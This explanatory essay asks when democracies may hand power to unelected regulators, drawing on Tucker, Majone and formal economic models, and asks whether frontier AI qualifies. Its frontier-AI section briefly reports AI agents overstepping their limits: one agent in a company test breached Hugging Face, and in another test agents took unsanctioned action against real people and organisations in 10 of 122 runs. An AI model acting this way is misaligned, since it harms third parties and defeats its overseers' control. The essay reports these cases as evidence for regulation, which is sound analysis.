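# When may a democracy delegate power to unelected regulators, and does frontier AI risk qualify?

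## What does it mean to give power to unelected regulators?

Political theorists and public lawyers use "delegation" to mean a legislature's transfer of decisions to a body that voters do not elect. Central banks set interest rates under this arrangement, and environmental agencies set limits on air pollution. The practice is old and common. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in *Unelected Power* (2018) that the marginal American lawmaker, meaning whoever makes the next binding rule, is an unelected regulator or judge. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament are asking whether the most capable AI systems need a regulator too.

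Car safety regulation is an ordinary example of this arrangement. Congress wanted fewer deaths on the roads, but its members could hardly vote on the strength of each seat-belt anchor. In 1966 they passed a law that told the executive branch to write safety standards for new cars, a job now done by unelected staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency runs cars into walls with crash-test dummies inside. Researchers then analyse the results, share them with the public and prescribe national standards, as the Associated Press journalist Garance Burke explains in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A manufacturer that breaks a standard can face a recall.

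Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Here Congress is the principal and the safety agency is the agent. Congress is itself the agent of the voters, so the regulator is two steps removed from the people it acts for. The regulator's mandate is the goal and powers the law gives it, and its discretion is the choice it has within that mandate. Because the agent usually knows more about the task than the principal does, it can do things the principal does not want and fails to prevent, which economists call agency slack. Examples would be a car regulator that went easy on manufacturers or one that pursued safety regardless of cost.

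A regulator's discretion depends largely on the wording of its mandate, which legislators often leave loose. Congress asked the Federal Communications Commission to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". It asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for air standards "requisite to protect the public health" with an "adequate margin of safety", which EPA officials have to turn into a number. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that when the EPA last revised its limit on fine particles in the air, it took three years to change one number, worked through 700,000 public comments and published a 200-page preamble. The volume of comments suggests that the public saw the decision as more than a calculation.

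Scholars of central banking also distinguish instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means to an aim that others have set, from goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim as well. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target and a committee of the Bank of England decides what interest rate will meet it, so the Bank has only instrument independence. A vague mandate can give a regulator goal independence unintentionally. For example, Congress requires the federal energy regulator to keep utility charges "just and reasonable", and the regulator must decide for itself what that means.

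### Degrees of insulation

Insulation is legal protection from day-to-day political direction. Tucker identifies it by three features: control over the policy instruments the legislature has delegated, job security for the people who make policy, and a budget that does not depend on a yearly vote. Regulators have these to very different degrees.

The EPA is an executive agency, so the president has leverage over it every day, which Tucker counts as partial democratic cover for what it does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, is less subject to presidential control but must ask Congress for its budget each year. It is therefore exposed to every shift of opinion in Congress, and can look to the president for protection. Americans usually call the SEC independent, but Tucker does not, because of its annual budget. His American examples of full independence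 are the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. His British examples include the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom.

That classification dates from 2018. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court overruled the ninety-year-old precedent that had allowed Congress to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Job security now protects American regulators much less than it did when Tucker drew up his list.

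Other democracies haven't settled on one pattern either. Germany's constitution leaves no room for independent agencies apart from the central bank, though Tucker doubts that practice matches the text. The French constitution puts the administration under the prime minister, so the constitutional court had to make an exception for independent agencies. Britain long resisted such agencies because ministers were supposed to answer to Parliament for everything, and it partly solved this problem by having select committees of MPs question regulators directly. In the United States, Tucker concludes, how insulated an agency is from politics rarely follows from any principle and instead reflects the balance of political power when Congress wrote the law.

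### Why delegation needs a defence

Voters can remove a government but not a regulator. In Tucker's account, when policy fails in a representative democracy, people blame the government of the day and vote it out, but stay loyal to the system. When the failure belongs to officials they cannot vote out, he worries that their anger may turn, "in slow motion", against the system of government itself.

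Voters have some indirect control over unelected regulators, because they can replace the legislators who created a regulator, and new legislators can amend or repeal its powers. How much control this gives voters depends on the country. The British Parliament can pass laws easily. In the United States, a bill can be blocked at so many stages that laws are hard to pass and hard to change, so a regulator may outlast several majorities that would not have created it.

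Expertise, the defence most people give first, does not settle the matter either. Tucker accepts that a regulator needs expertise but denies that this justifies letting it decide, since an independent body of experts could publicly advise a politician who then decides. He instead justifies delegation by the credible commitment problem, the difficulty of keeping a policy promise that politicians will later be tempted to break. This is one of several criteria he proposes.

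Arguments about regulators go wrong when they confuse legality, effectiveness and legitimacy. A delegation is legal if the constitution allows it and the regulator keeps within its powers; American courts ask whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. It is effective if the regulator gets better results than the politicians would have. It is legitimate if citizens, including those who dislike a particular decision, have good reason to accept the regulator's right to make it. Tucker uses American competition law to show that a policy can be legal and effective without being legitimate. Congress wrote very vague objectives, and judges later changed which school of economic thought they used to apply them. No court would call the change unlawful, and plenty of economists think it improved the results. Tucker still objects, because elected representatives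 never chose the policy.

Effectiveness and democratic control can also conflict. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and dates it to 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to govern the railways. Governing a complicated technology takes specialists, and the more specialised their work becomes, the less courts, Congress and the public can follow it. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case that depended partly on the modelling of emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks that the Court's recent rulings against agencies respond to a real loss of accountability, but that they reduce the government's competence at a time when advanced AI and other new risks call for more of it.

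### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program and answer questions across many fields. The definition changes as the technology improves, which makes it awkward to write into law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, therefore sets financial thresholds. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These thresholds are easy to apply, but the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company keeps to itself. That leaves out the kind of incident that preceded the bill, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's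 models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was running in a company test on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The case for a regulator rests mostly on catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale. Statutes define that scale by deaths, injuries or monetary damage. Most of the discussion concerns three kinds of harm.

Weapons uplift is the help a model could give someone trying to make a biological, chemical or similar weapon. Evidence of it is hard to publish because a full demonstration would serve as instructions. Weapons uplift is still part of the political dispute over testing. In November 2026, ABC News reported critics' fears that the White House might politicise government decisions on AI affecting "everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons". Their complaint is about who judges the danger, so it is not evidence of how large the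 danger is.

Cyberattacks have a more visible record. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This count is rough because it depends on victims reporting attacks and investigators judging whether AI played a part. Controlled tests also show a rapid increase in AI's cyber capabilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had found that the length of cyber task a model could finish unaided was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

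Loss of human control covers cases in which an AI system pursues ends that nobody authorised and people cannot reliably stop it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test, with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

### Who holds power over frontier models now

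As of early December 2026, the US Congress has passed no statute that gives an agency a mandate over frontier models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, tests them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It fails Tucker's tests, although ABC News describes it as independent. It hired and fired a director within days in April, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

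Other parts of the federal government also deal with AI. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October, which has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). A Justice Department task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, but its founding memorandum gives it no role in setting safety standards for models (National Law Review 2026, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may go to China. The government can also act abruptly, and its intervention in June took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The federal government plainly has power over frontier models, but Congress has not specified what that power should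 be used for.

Several bills would change that. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, has run into a dispute over state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants federal law to override only weaker state laws, and that her Republican co-author has not agreed to her changes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January.

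The European Union has gone furthest in delegating power by law. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents.

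These are real powers, but the evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* objects that the heaviest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office is also not an independent agency in Tucker's sense, since it belongs to the Commission, the EU's executive. Voters do not elect the commissioners, though the European Parliament can dismiss them as a body. Member states have a voice through an AI Board, and there is also a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum.

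Britain comes closest to Tucker's alternative, in which experts advise and politicians decide. Its AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside government with no frontier AI statute behind it, and it has access to models only because companies cooperate. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham published the letter, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and asked the companies to be transparent, but did not order them to do anything.

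Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs has proposed a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block deployment. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision. In central banking terms, ministers would set the goal and the regulator would control the instruments used to meet it.

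## What conditions have been proposed for legitimate delegation?

Tucker's Principles for Delegation are among the most detailed conditions proposed. His seven delegation criteria cover whether a legislature should hand a task to an independent agency, and his design precepts cover how to set the agency up. Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz reprint both in *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* (Money and Banking, 2018), where they also score three American regulators. Tucker wrote the principles mainly for agencies protected from both the legislature and the executive.

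### Why expertise is not enough

American reformers of the early twentieth century defended independent agencies because they employed experts. Tucker objects that experts can advise in public while a politician decides, as happened in Britain during his own career. In the early 1990s, ministers still set interest rates but agreed to publish the Bank of England's advice. Tucker recalls in an interview, the Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, that this arrangement lasted a little over five years. Ministers therefore already had the Bank's expertise when a new Labour government let it set rates in 1997, and independence added a more credible promise about inflation.

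Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, reached a similar view twenty years before Tucker's book. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), he points out that elected politicians write detailed tax laws and that parliamentary committees can hire experts. He also considers two less flattering explanations for delegation, that it saves legislators time and that it lets them avoid blame. He sees merit in both but thinks neither explains why European governments, which had seldom used independent regulators, began to use them so much.

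His own explanation is credibility. Elected politicians hold office for a limited time and cannot bind their successors. A company cannot move a water network once it is built, so politicians may be tempted to force the company's prices below cost. Companies that foresee this will not invest enough. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from treating utilities this way.

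### The seven criteria

Tucker would give a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if it meets all seven criteria.

One proposed condition is that the legislature must be able to specify the goal. Britain's 2% inflation target meets this condition. Parliament's law requires price stability, so ministers who chose 10% would invite a court challenge, and inflation figures come out every month, so anyone can compare them with the target. Tucker told the Mercatus Center that the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, on which he sat for eleven years, never discussed its objective, so members who disagreed knew that they disagreed about the economy. The SEC does not meet the condition, because Congress asked it to protect investors, keep markets orderly and help companies raise capital without specifying how to weigh these goals against each other. When a new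 president's appointee put more weight on raising capital, Tucker thought the shift perfectly reasonable, but he does not want a fully independent official to make that kind of choice.

Tucker would delegate only where public preferences are reasonably stable and the problem imposes a major social cost. He sees no constituency for high inflation, apart perhaps from a few hedge funds, and none for more financial crises. He thinks American environmental policy fails the first condition, because many voters welcomed the first Trump administration's changes at the EPA while others thought them terrible. Agreement among climate scientists does not change this, since the condition is about what the public wants government to do.

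There must also be a problem of credible commitment. Suppose inflation has run at 10% for years and a government promises 2%. Workers and managers do not believe it, so they agree on wages that allow for 10% inflation. The government can now reach 2% only by causing a severe recession, so it lets inflation stay at 10%. Nobody gains from the higher inflation, and the promise failed only because people expected it to fail. Officials who do not face re-election can keep to the target more easily, and wage bargainers who know this may agree to smaller raises.

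This criterion alone excludes very little. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker concedes that every part of government has commitment problems. Two decades earlier, Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, had suggested in an essay that governments might delegate much more on these grounds. Tucker therefore relies on his other criteria to limit what a legislature may delegate.

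Tucker requires good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and a community of experts outside it. Regulators know that banks with more capital are less likely to fail. They do not know how much a higher capital requirement this year would slow lending next year, so Tucker would not ask an agency to smooth the credit cycle. Outside experts matter because somebody has to be able to contradict the agency, and if a field has only two experts and one of them makes the policy, the public can hear from only one outside expert.

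Tucker holds that an agency must not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or in ways that shift political power. This condition applies to the agency's choices rather than to the effects of its policies. When central banks bought bonds with newly created money after 2008, a policy called quantitative easing, they pushed up the price of assets that rich people own. Tucker accepts this but does not believe that officials were deciding whether to help the rich. A central bank that steered credit towards a struggling region or a favoured industry would be choosing who gains, and he would leave that choice to elected politicians.

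The legislature must be able to oversee the agency and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working. Tucker thinks the relevant committee of the US House of Representatives is too large to question the Federal Reserve properly. It has about 70 members, each with a few minutes, so a witness can easily avoid a hard exchange. He thinks British select committees question witnesses better, and cites a political scientist's comparison of the transcripts. Some European parliaments, possibly including Britain's, have created more independent agencies than they can effectively oversee.

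Finally, society must be able to reward officials with esteem. Officials who do not need votes need another motive, and Tucker thinks central bankers care about their reputation for doing the job they were given. Esteem can discipline them only if other people notice when they miss their goal, so the legislature must have specified one. Tucker thinks Britain and the United States can still reward officials this way, but warns that this ability can erode.

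### How to set the agency up

An agency that deserves independence can still be badly designed. When a law sets several objectives for an agency, Tucker wants the legislature to rank them, so that the agency pursues a lower one only after it has met the higher. The Bank of England's monetary mandate puts price stability first and the health of the economy second. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, by contrast, has to balance consumer protection, market integrity and competition without any weighting from Parliament.

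Decisions should be made by a committee whose members each have one vote. Voting spreads power, shows the public where members disagree and makes it harder for one official to pursue a private goal instead of the legislature's. Tucker, who helped negotiate the Bank's arrangements, thinks seven or nine members is about right. A much larger committee depends on its chair to keep order, and a smaller one is prone to groupthink. Members should serve long, staggered terms, and more than one politician should have to agree to each appointment, so that nobody can fill the committee with allies.

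The agency should also publish operating principles that explain how it will use its discretion. Tucker contrasts this with how central banks handled emergency lending before the 2008 crisis. He adds that the agency should not write criminal law or impose ruinous fines, and that it should restrict individual freedom no more than its goal requires. If it has several missions, each should have its own committee, and most members should serve on only one, because a single committee will tend to concentrate on the most prominent mission.

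Emergencies have separate rules because an agency in a crisis may hold powers that nobody expected it to use so broadly. Before using a power in a way legislators never contemplated, the agency should try to consult leading elected representatives, as Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done. If the agency needs more power, elected politicians must grant it openly and make clear whether the agency keeps its independence in the meantime. They should not suspend its independence informally.

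Tucker combines the question of who holds a power now with the question of whether the policy meets his principles:

| | Meets the principles | Could meet them | Cannot meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent agency decides** | Legitimate, and people are better off | Legitimacy problem that reform can fix | Legitimacy problem that reform cannot fix |
| **Politicians decide** | Does not arise | Society misses a benefit | Sensible |

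One cell is empty because the principles describe an insulated agency, so a policy that politicians still control cannot already meet them. The other cells distinguish two kinds of mistake. A legislature can delegate something it should have kept, which damages legitimacy, or keep something it could have delegated well, which deprives people of some of the benefit of better policy. Tucker believes both happen, and told the Mercatus Center that Europe has too many independent agencies and the United States possibly too few.

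Tucker's remarks on particular policies suggest which cells some of them belong in. Bank supervision looks like a problem that reform can fix. Supervisors insist they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks a clearer objective would help. American environmental policy seems to fit the cell marked "sensible", because voters disagree about its purpose and the president retains control of the EPA.

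### Scoring three American regulators

In Money and Banking, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz assessed the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lending to households. The judgments are theirs, not Tucker's, and describe the agencies as they stood in 2018.

The Fed meets the conditions for delegation well, though not perfectly, on monetary policy. Congress gave it several goals without ranking them, but the Fed interprets its mandate with an emphasis on low and stable inflation, so outsiders can check its choices and results. It does worse on financial resilience, the ability of the financial system to withstand shocks. Congress never stated how much resilience it wanted, much of the evidence is confidential to individual banks, and officials settle many standards with foreign regulators in closed meetings. The effects of the instruments are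 also hard to predict. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz still find the case for independence "compelling" in both areas because the commitment problem is so strong. They would address the gaps with clearer limits on emergency lending and on unconventional measures such as large bond purchases.

The SEC has less independence and, for most of its history, needed less. It mainly made companies disclose information and enforced the law, which raised no serious commitment problem. Since the 2008 crisis it has also had to help keep the financial system stable, and here politicians may prefer to let a boom continue because it pleases voters and donors. Independence would suit only the stability work. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz ask whether the United States should separate that work from the rest, as Britain did in 2012.

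The CFPB fits Tucker's conditions least well. Consumer protection is intensely political, neither the policy nor the tools had settled, and legislators had no clear basis for judging the bureau's performance. Yet Congress funded it through the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote. Tucker also objects that a single official made its policy. The funding arrangement did not keep politics out, as the president's budget director took over as acting head after the 2016 election.

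The conclusion from the scoring depends heavily on the weight given to each criterion. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz found that the Fed fell short on several criteria for financial resilience but still recommended independence, treating most of the shortfalls as problems to fix rather than reasons to deny it.

### Relying on procedure instead of a checklist

Many lawyers would say a democracy does not need such a list. They consider a delegation legitimate if an elected legislature validly made it, the agency follows fair procedures, and judges can strike down decisions that break the rules. Tucker calls this view "legal liberalism".

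Majone supplies much of the evidence for requiring regulators to explain their decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required American agencies to decide individual cases much as a court would, but set looser requirements for writing general rules. As environmental and safety rules multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, federal judges demanded more, and eventually an agency had to support a new rule with a more elaborate record than Congress had envisaged for individual cases. When an agency must explain itself, critics, other experts and judges can challenge its reasoning. In Britain in the 1990s, courts seldom intervened in utility regulation, and they had little to review when regulators gave no reasons. Majone concludes that governments should answer doubts about legitimacy by strengthening regulators' accountability rather than reducing their independence.

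This approach has a practical advantage over Tucker's because it can work when legislators cannot agree on one clear goal, as is usually the case. But judges can only hold an agency to the goal the legislature chose, and sometimes the legislature has not really chosen one. In American competition law, Tucker's example of a legal policy without legitimacy, the courts changed the policy themselves, so court review could not have caught the problem. The economist Luigi Zingales adds, in a reply to a critical review of Tucker's book, that the older approach to competition law treated the political power of large companies as a danger in itself. President Reagan's choice of judges, a political decision that Congress did not openly debate, helped displace that approach.

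Tucker would keep judicial review but vary its intensity. If an agency meets his principles and no basic rights are at stake, judges should ask only whether its decision was unreasonable. If it does not meet them and basic rights are at stake, judges should examine the merits of the decision.

Majone also limits what a legislature may delegate, so his account is not purely procedural. He argues that independent regulators may handle efficiency-enhancing policies, which can leave everyone better off, and that citizens can judge these regulators by results. Redistributive policies, in which one group gains what another loses, need the authority of elected majorities. He thinks this is one reason European governments kept control of welfare policy while giving Brussels wide regulatory powers, since each country's welfare system rests on its own political compromises.

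The distinction can be hard to apply. Regulating a water company's prices can encourage investment that benefits everybody, but any particular price also divides money between customers and shareholders. Majone recognises that regulation can have side effects too, since an environmental rule may destroy jobs and a merger decision may affect industrial policy. Where these effects are large, he wants elected politicians to be able to overrule the regulator in public. In Germany the economics minister could approve a merger that the competition authority had blocked, but first had to obtain another independent body's opinion and weigh the merger's advantages against the authority's findings. Ministers rarely approved one. An agency is not independent if politicians can overrule it without consequences for themselves, but it loses legitimacy if overruling it is nearly impossible.

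Majone sorts whole policies by type, while Tucker looks at the choices a mandate leaves to the regulator. Tucker's version can allow delegation of a policy that greatly affects who gains and loses, provided elected politicians have already settled the main trade-off.

### Are all the conditions necessary?

Tucker presents his principles as both necessary and sufficient for legitimacy. Jens van 't Klooster, a philosopher who reviewed Tucker's book in 2020, counted between 17 and more than 40 conditions, depending on how one treats the sub-clauses. If every one is necessary, an agency that can impose a ruinous fine is illegitimate for that reason alone, which van 't Klooster finds implausible. Tucker takes a familiar objection to unelected power, such as the lack of public consent, and adds conditions until the objection no longer applies. Van 't Klooster notes that this method can show that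 an agency that meets all the conditions is legitimate, but not that an agency that misses one is illegitimate.

A 2018 review in The American Interest treats the list as a guide to best practice for legislators, who will keep delegating regardless of what theorists think. This reading is more realistic, but under it the list no longer rules anything out. In the review's own example, Congress told the Federal Housing Finance Agency to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect financial stability, and gave it a head whom the president could remove only for cause and a budget outside annual appropriations. Those goals conflict, and choosing between them creates winners and losers, yet a legislator who treated the criteria only as good practice could still have voted for the arrangement.

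A middle position is that only some of the conditions are strictly necessary, and Tucker's own lectures point towards it. When he summarised his principles at Columbia University in 2018, he listed only three tests for whether to delegate: settled public preferences, a commitment problem, and no big choices about distribution or values. He moved the clear objective to the rules on design. The conditions also seem to guard against different problems. If the goal is vague, the public is divided, or the agency must decide who loses, unelected officials end up making a choice that belongs to voters. If outside experts are scarce or officials do not care about their reputation, the agency may do its job badly. The conditions that guard against the first problem have the better claim to be strictly necessary.

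Whoever applies the criteria also needs authority to do so. Tucker accepts that only politics can settle what counts as political, so he leaves the judgment to public debate centred on the legislature. He hopes that the principles will become a political norm that judges also respect. The weakness is that he relies on legislators to restrain themselves, though by his own account American legislators have strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. The economist Diane Coyle, whose review Zingales was answering, questioned whether elected politicians can give legitimacy to anyone, since polls show they are among the people the public trusts least. Zingales replied that giving more decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove would only deepen the distrust.

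Van 't Klooster asks a harder question: how can a decision to delegate be undemocratic if a democratic legislature made it? Tucker answers with what he calls a robustness test. He asks whether citizens from the main Western political traditions, including conservatives, liberals, republicans and social democrats, would each have reasons of their own to accept an agency that met his principles. This gives the principles some authority beyond his own opinion, but an explanation of why citizens might accept agencies that comply still doesn't show why they must reject those that don't.

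The Bank of England, in its monetary role, is the strongest candidate for passing all seven criteria. Tucker rates the British system above the American one because elected politicians choose the inflation target. But whether the Bank meets the distribution criterion is disputed. Van 't Klooster argues that central banks hold down prices by slowing growth and keeping some people out of work, and that no mandate tells them exactly how much unemployment to accept. He cites a Bank of England estimate that its bond purchases added around £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of households and an average of £350,000 to that of the wealthiest. A more precise mandate would leave officials fewer such choices, but politicians would have to revise it often, which would undermine the independence it was meant to protect. On Tucker's reading, the Bank passes because its officials did not set out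 to choose winners. If the criterion also covers choices that officials cannot avoid while pursuing another goal, probably no central bank passes.

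## What do formal models say about when to delegate?

Economists have approached Tucker's question by formally modeling what officials want and what voters can observe, then working out who would make the better decisions. The models leave out most of political life, but they show which assumption each conclusion depends on. Two of the best-known models differ on whether to trust an unelected official when nobody will know for years if the official was right. An AI safety regulator would probably be in that position.

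### Votes and reputation

Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) compares two officials who could do the same job: a politician, who wants to win the next election, and a bureaucrat, who wants to be seen as capable, either to get better jobs later or out of pride. The nearest real examples are an American president and a central banker.

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a policy's result is the sum of the official's ability, effort and luck. Voters and professional colleagues see only the total. Officials dislike effort, and they choose how hard to work before they know how well suited they are to the task. Alesina and Tabellini rule out contracts that pay for results, because governments have many goals that are hard to measure. If society could write such contracts, a bureaucrat would always be the best choice.

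A colleague who watches the bureaucrat knows roughly how much effort to expect and attributes the rest of the result to ability and luck. If ability has variance A across people and luck has variance N, the colleague attributes a share A/(A + N) of any unexpected success to the bureaucrat's ability. This share is the bureaucrat's marginal incentive, the extra reward for one more unit of effort. Observers expect this effort, so it doesn't mislead them, but a bureaucrat who slacked would look less able than they are.

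Voters re-elect a politician if the result is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement, so doing better than that gains the politician nothing. The chance of winning is one half. An extra unit of effort raises it by the height of the bell curve at its centre, 0.399/√(A + N). More uncertainty of any kind flattens the curve, so effort does less to change the election result.

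This is why the bureaucrat has the advantage in technical tasks. Suppose luck has variance 1 and a task becomes more technical, so that the variance of talent rises from 1 to 4. The bureaucrat's incentive rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because good results are now better evidence of talent. The politician's falls from 0.28 to 0.18, because the election now depends more on talent, which effort cannot change. In this model the bureaucrat is no more talented than the politician but has a stronger reason to appear talented. Professional colleagues may also judge technical work better than voters can, which would reduce the noise only for the bureaucrat.

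### How noise changes the comparison

Noise in the results weakens both officials' incentives, and Alesina and Tabellini conclude that it gives no general reason to prefer either official. It does not weaken the two incentives equally, though. The figures below apply their formulas but do not come from their article. If ability has variance 1, luck has standard deviation s, and a good reputation is worth as much to the bureaucrat as office is to the politician, then the bureaucrat's marginal incentive is 1/(1 + s²) and the politician's is 0.399/√(1 + s²).

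| Noise (s) | Bureaucrat's incentive | Politician's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2.3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

With no noise, the bureaucrat's incentive is 1, the level society would choose, since a unit of effort produces a unit of benefit. The politician has the stronger incentive once s rises above about 2.3, where luck varies a little more than twice as widely as ability. That threshold falls to about 0.76 if office is worth twice as much as a good reputation, and rises to about 4.9 if office is worth half as much. The politician's lead at high noise is small, and at s = 5 neither official has much reason to work hard.

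### Goals that change and losers who need paying

In an earlier working paper of the same title, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) add a second task and let voters change their minds about which of the two they want done. The law must set the bureaucrat's mandate before anyone knows which task voters will want. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they will want the first task and a 30% chance that they will want the second. The best fixed mandate names the first, and the bureaucrat puts all their effort into it because observers will judge them on it. Voters then get nothing from that effort 30% of the time. A politician can wait to see which task voters want and then do it.

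This result gives a reason for Tucker's condition that public preferences be settled. Alesina and Tabellini use the example of foreign policy, where American opinion changed greatly after 11 September 2001. Frontier AI could be similar. If Congress wrote a mandate around biological weapons and voters later worried more about losing control of AI systems, the regulator would keep working on weapons. A politician could revise the mandate and leave the bureaucrat to carry it out, as the British government does with the inflation target. But someone must be able to state the new goal each time, and Alesina and Tabellini think some fields have too many contingencies to specify.

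Even when voters' wishes stay the same, a mandate can also misdirect effort if some of the work is easier to measure than the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and effort spent on one makes the other harder. If the principal rewards only the task it can measure, the agent neglects the other. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get less teaching of what the tests leave out. The principal can weaken the reward for the measurable task, sometimes to the point of paying a flat salary, or give the two tasks to different people. An AI regulator could count its completed audits far more easily than it could show that it had noticed a new danger early. A legislature that judged it on audits would probably get more audits and less searching for new dangers.

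Politicians have another advantage when a policy leaves some people worse off. In the 2004 working paper, two groups benefit from different projects, and one project harms the other group. A bureaucrat told to maximise total benefit accounts for the harm when choosing how much of each project to do, but compensates nobody. A politician who needs both groups' votes moves money between them until they are equally well off. The paper's example is a badly needed road that lowers the value of nearby homes. The bureaucrat may build a better road, but the politician can arrange compensation for the homeowners. The politician also works less hard on the projects, because one failure can now lose the election. The published version, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), keeps the conclusions about changing preferences and compensation.

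Commitment problems favour delegating to a bureaucrat, because the law can give a bureaucrat a narrower goal than voters have. A central bank that answers only for inflation has no reason to create surprise inflation to cut unemployment, whereas a politician answers to voters for both. Short horizons also favour delegation. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, which found that American states with elected utility regulators had lower electricity prices than states with appointed ones, and suspect that the low prices reduced investment.

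An independent watchdog can help with politicians' short horizons without holding power, by telling voters what a politician is doing so that they judge the politician on better information. The AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November came close to this, although Burnham could have chosen not to publish it.

Lobbying is another reason to delegate to a bureaucrat where courts reliably punish bribery. In the 2004 paper, an industry can bribe either official but can give campaign contributions only to the politician, so the bureaucrat is harder to capture. Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge in a footnote that this advantage shrinks if the industry can offer regulators well-paid jobs after they leave office, which AI companies can afford to do.

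### Popular decisions and right decisions

Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), assume officials have different motives. Their officials like being in office, but they also want to leave a legacy by doing what they personally think best. In each of two periods, somebody must choose between two actions. Voters believe that one action, the popular one, is right with probability p, which is above one half. The official knows which action is right. With probability π the official shares the voters' interests, and otherwise wants the opposite.

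Each right decision counts for one point. If voters decide by referendum, they take the popular action in both periods and can expect 2p. An official whom nobody can remove follows their own preference in both periods, which gives 2π. An elected politician's behaviour depends on δ, the value of staying in office for the second period divided by the value of taking their preferred action in the first. If δ is above 1 and voters learn nothing before the election, the politician takes the popular action in the first period, whatever they know. In the second period they face no further election, so they follow their own preference. This gives p + π, which is midway between the other two scores and so is never the best.

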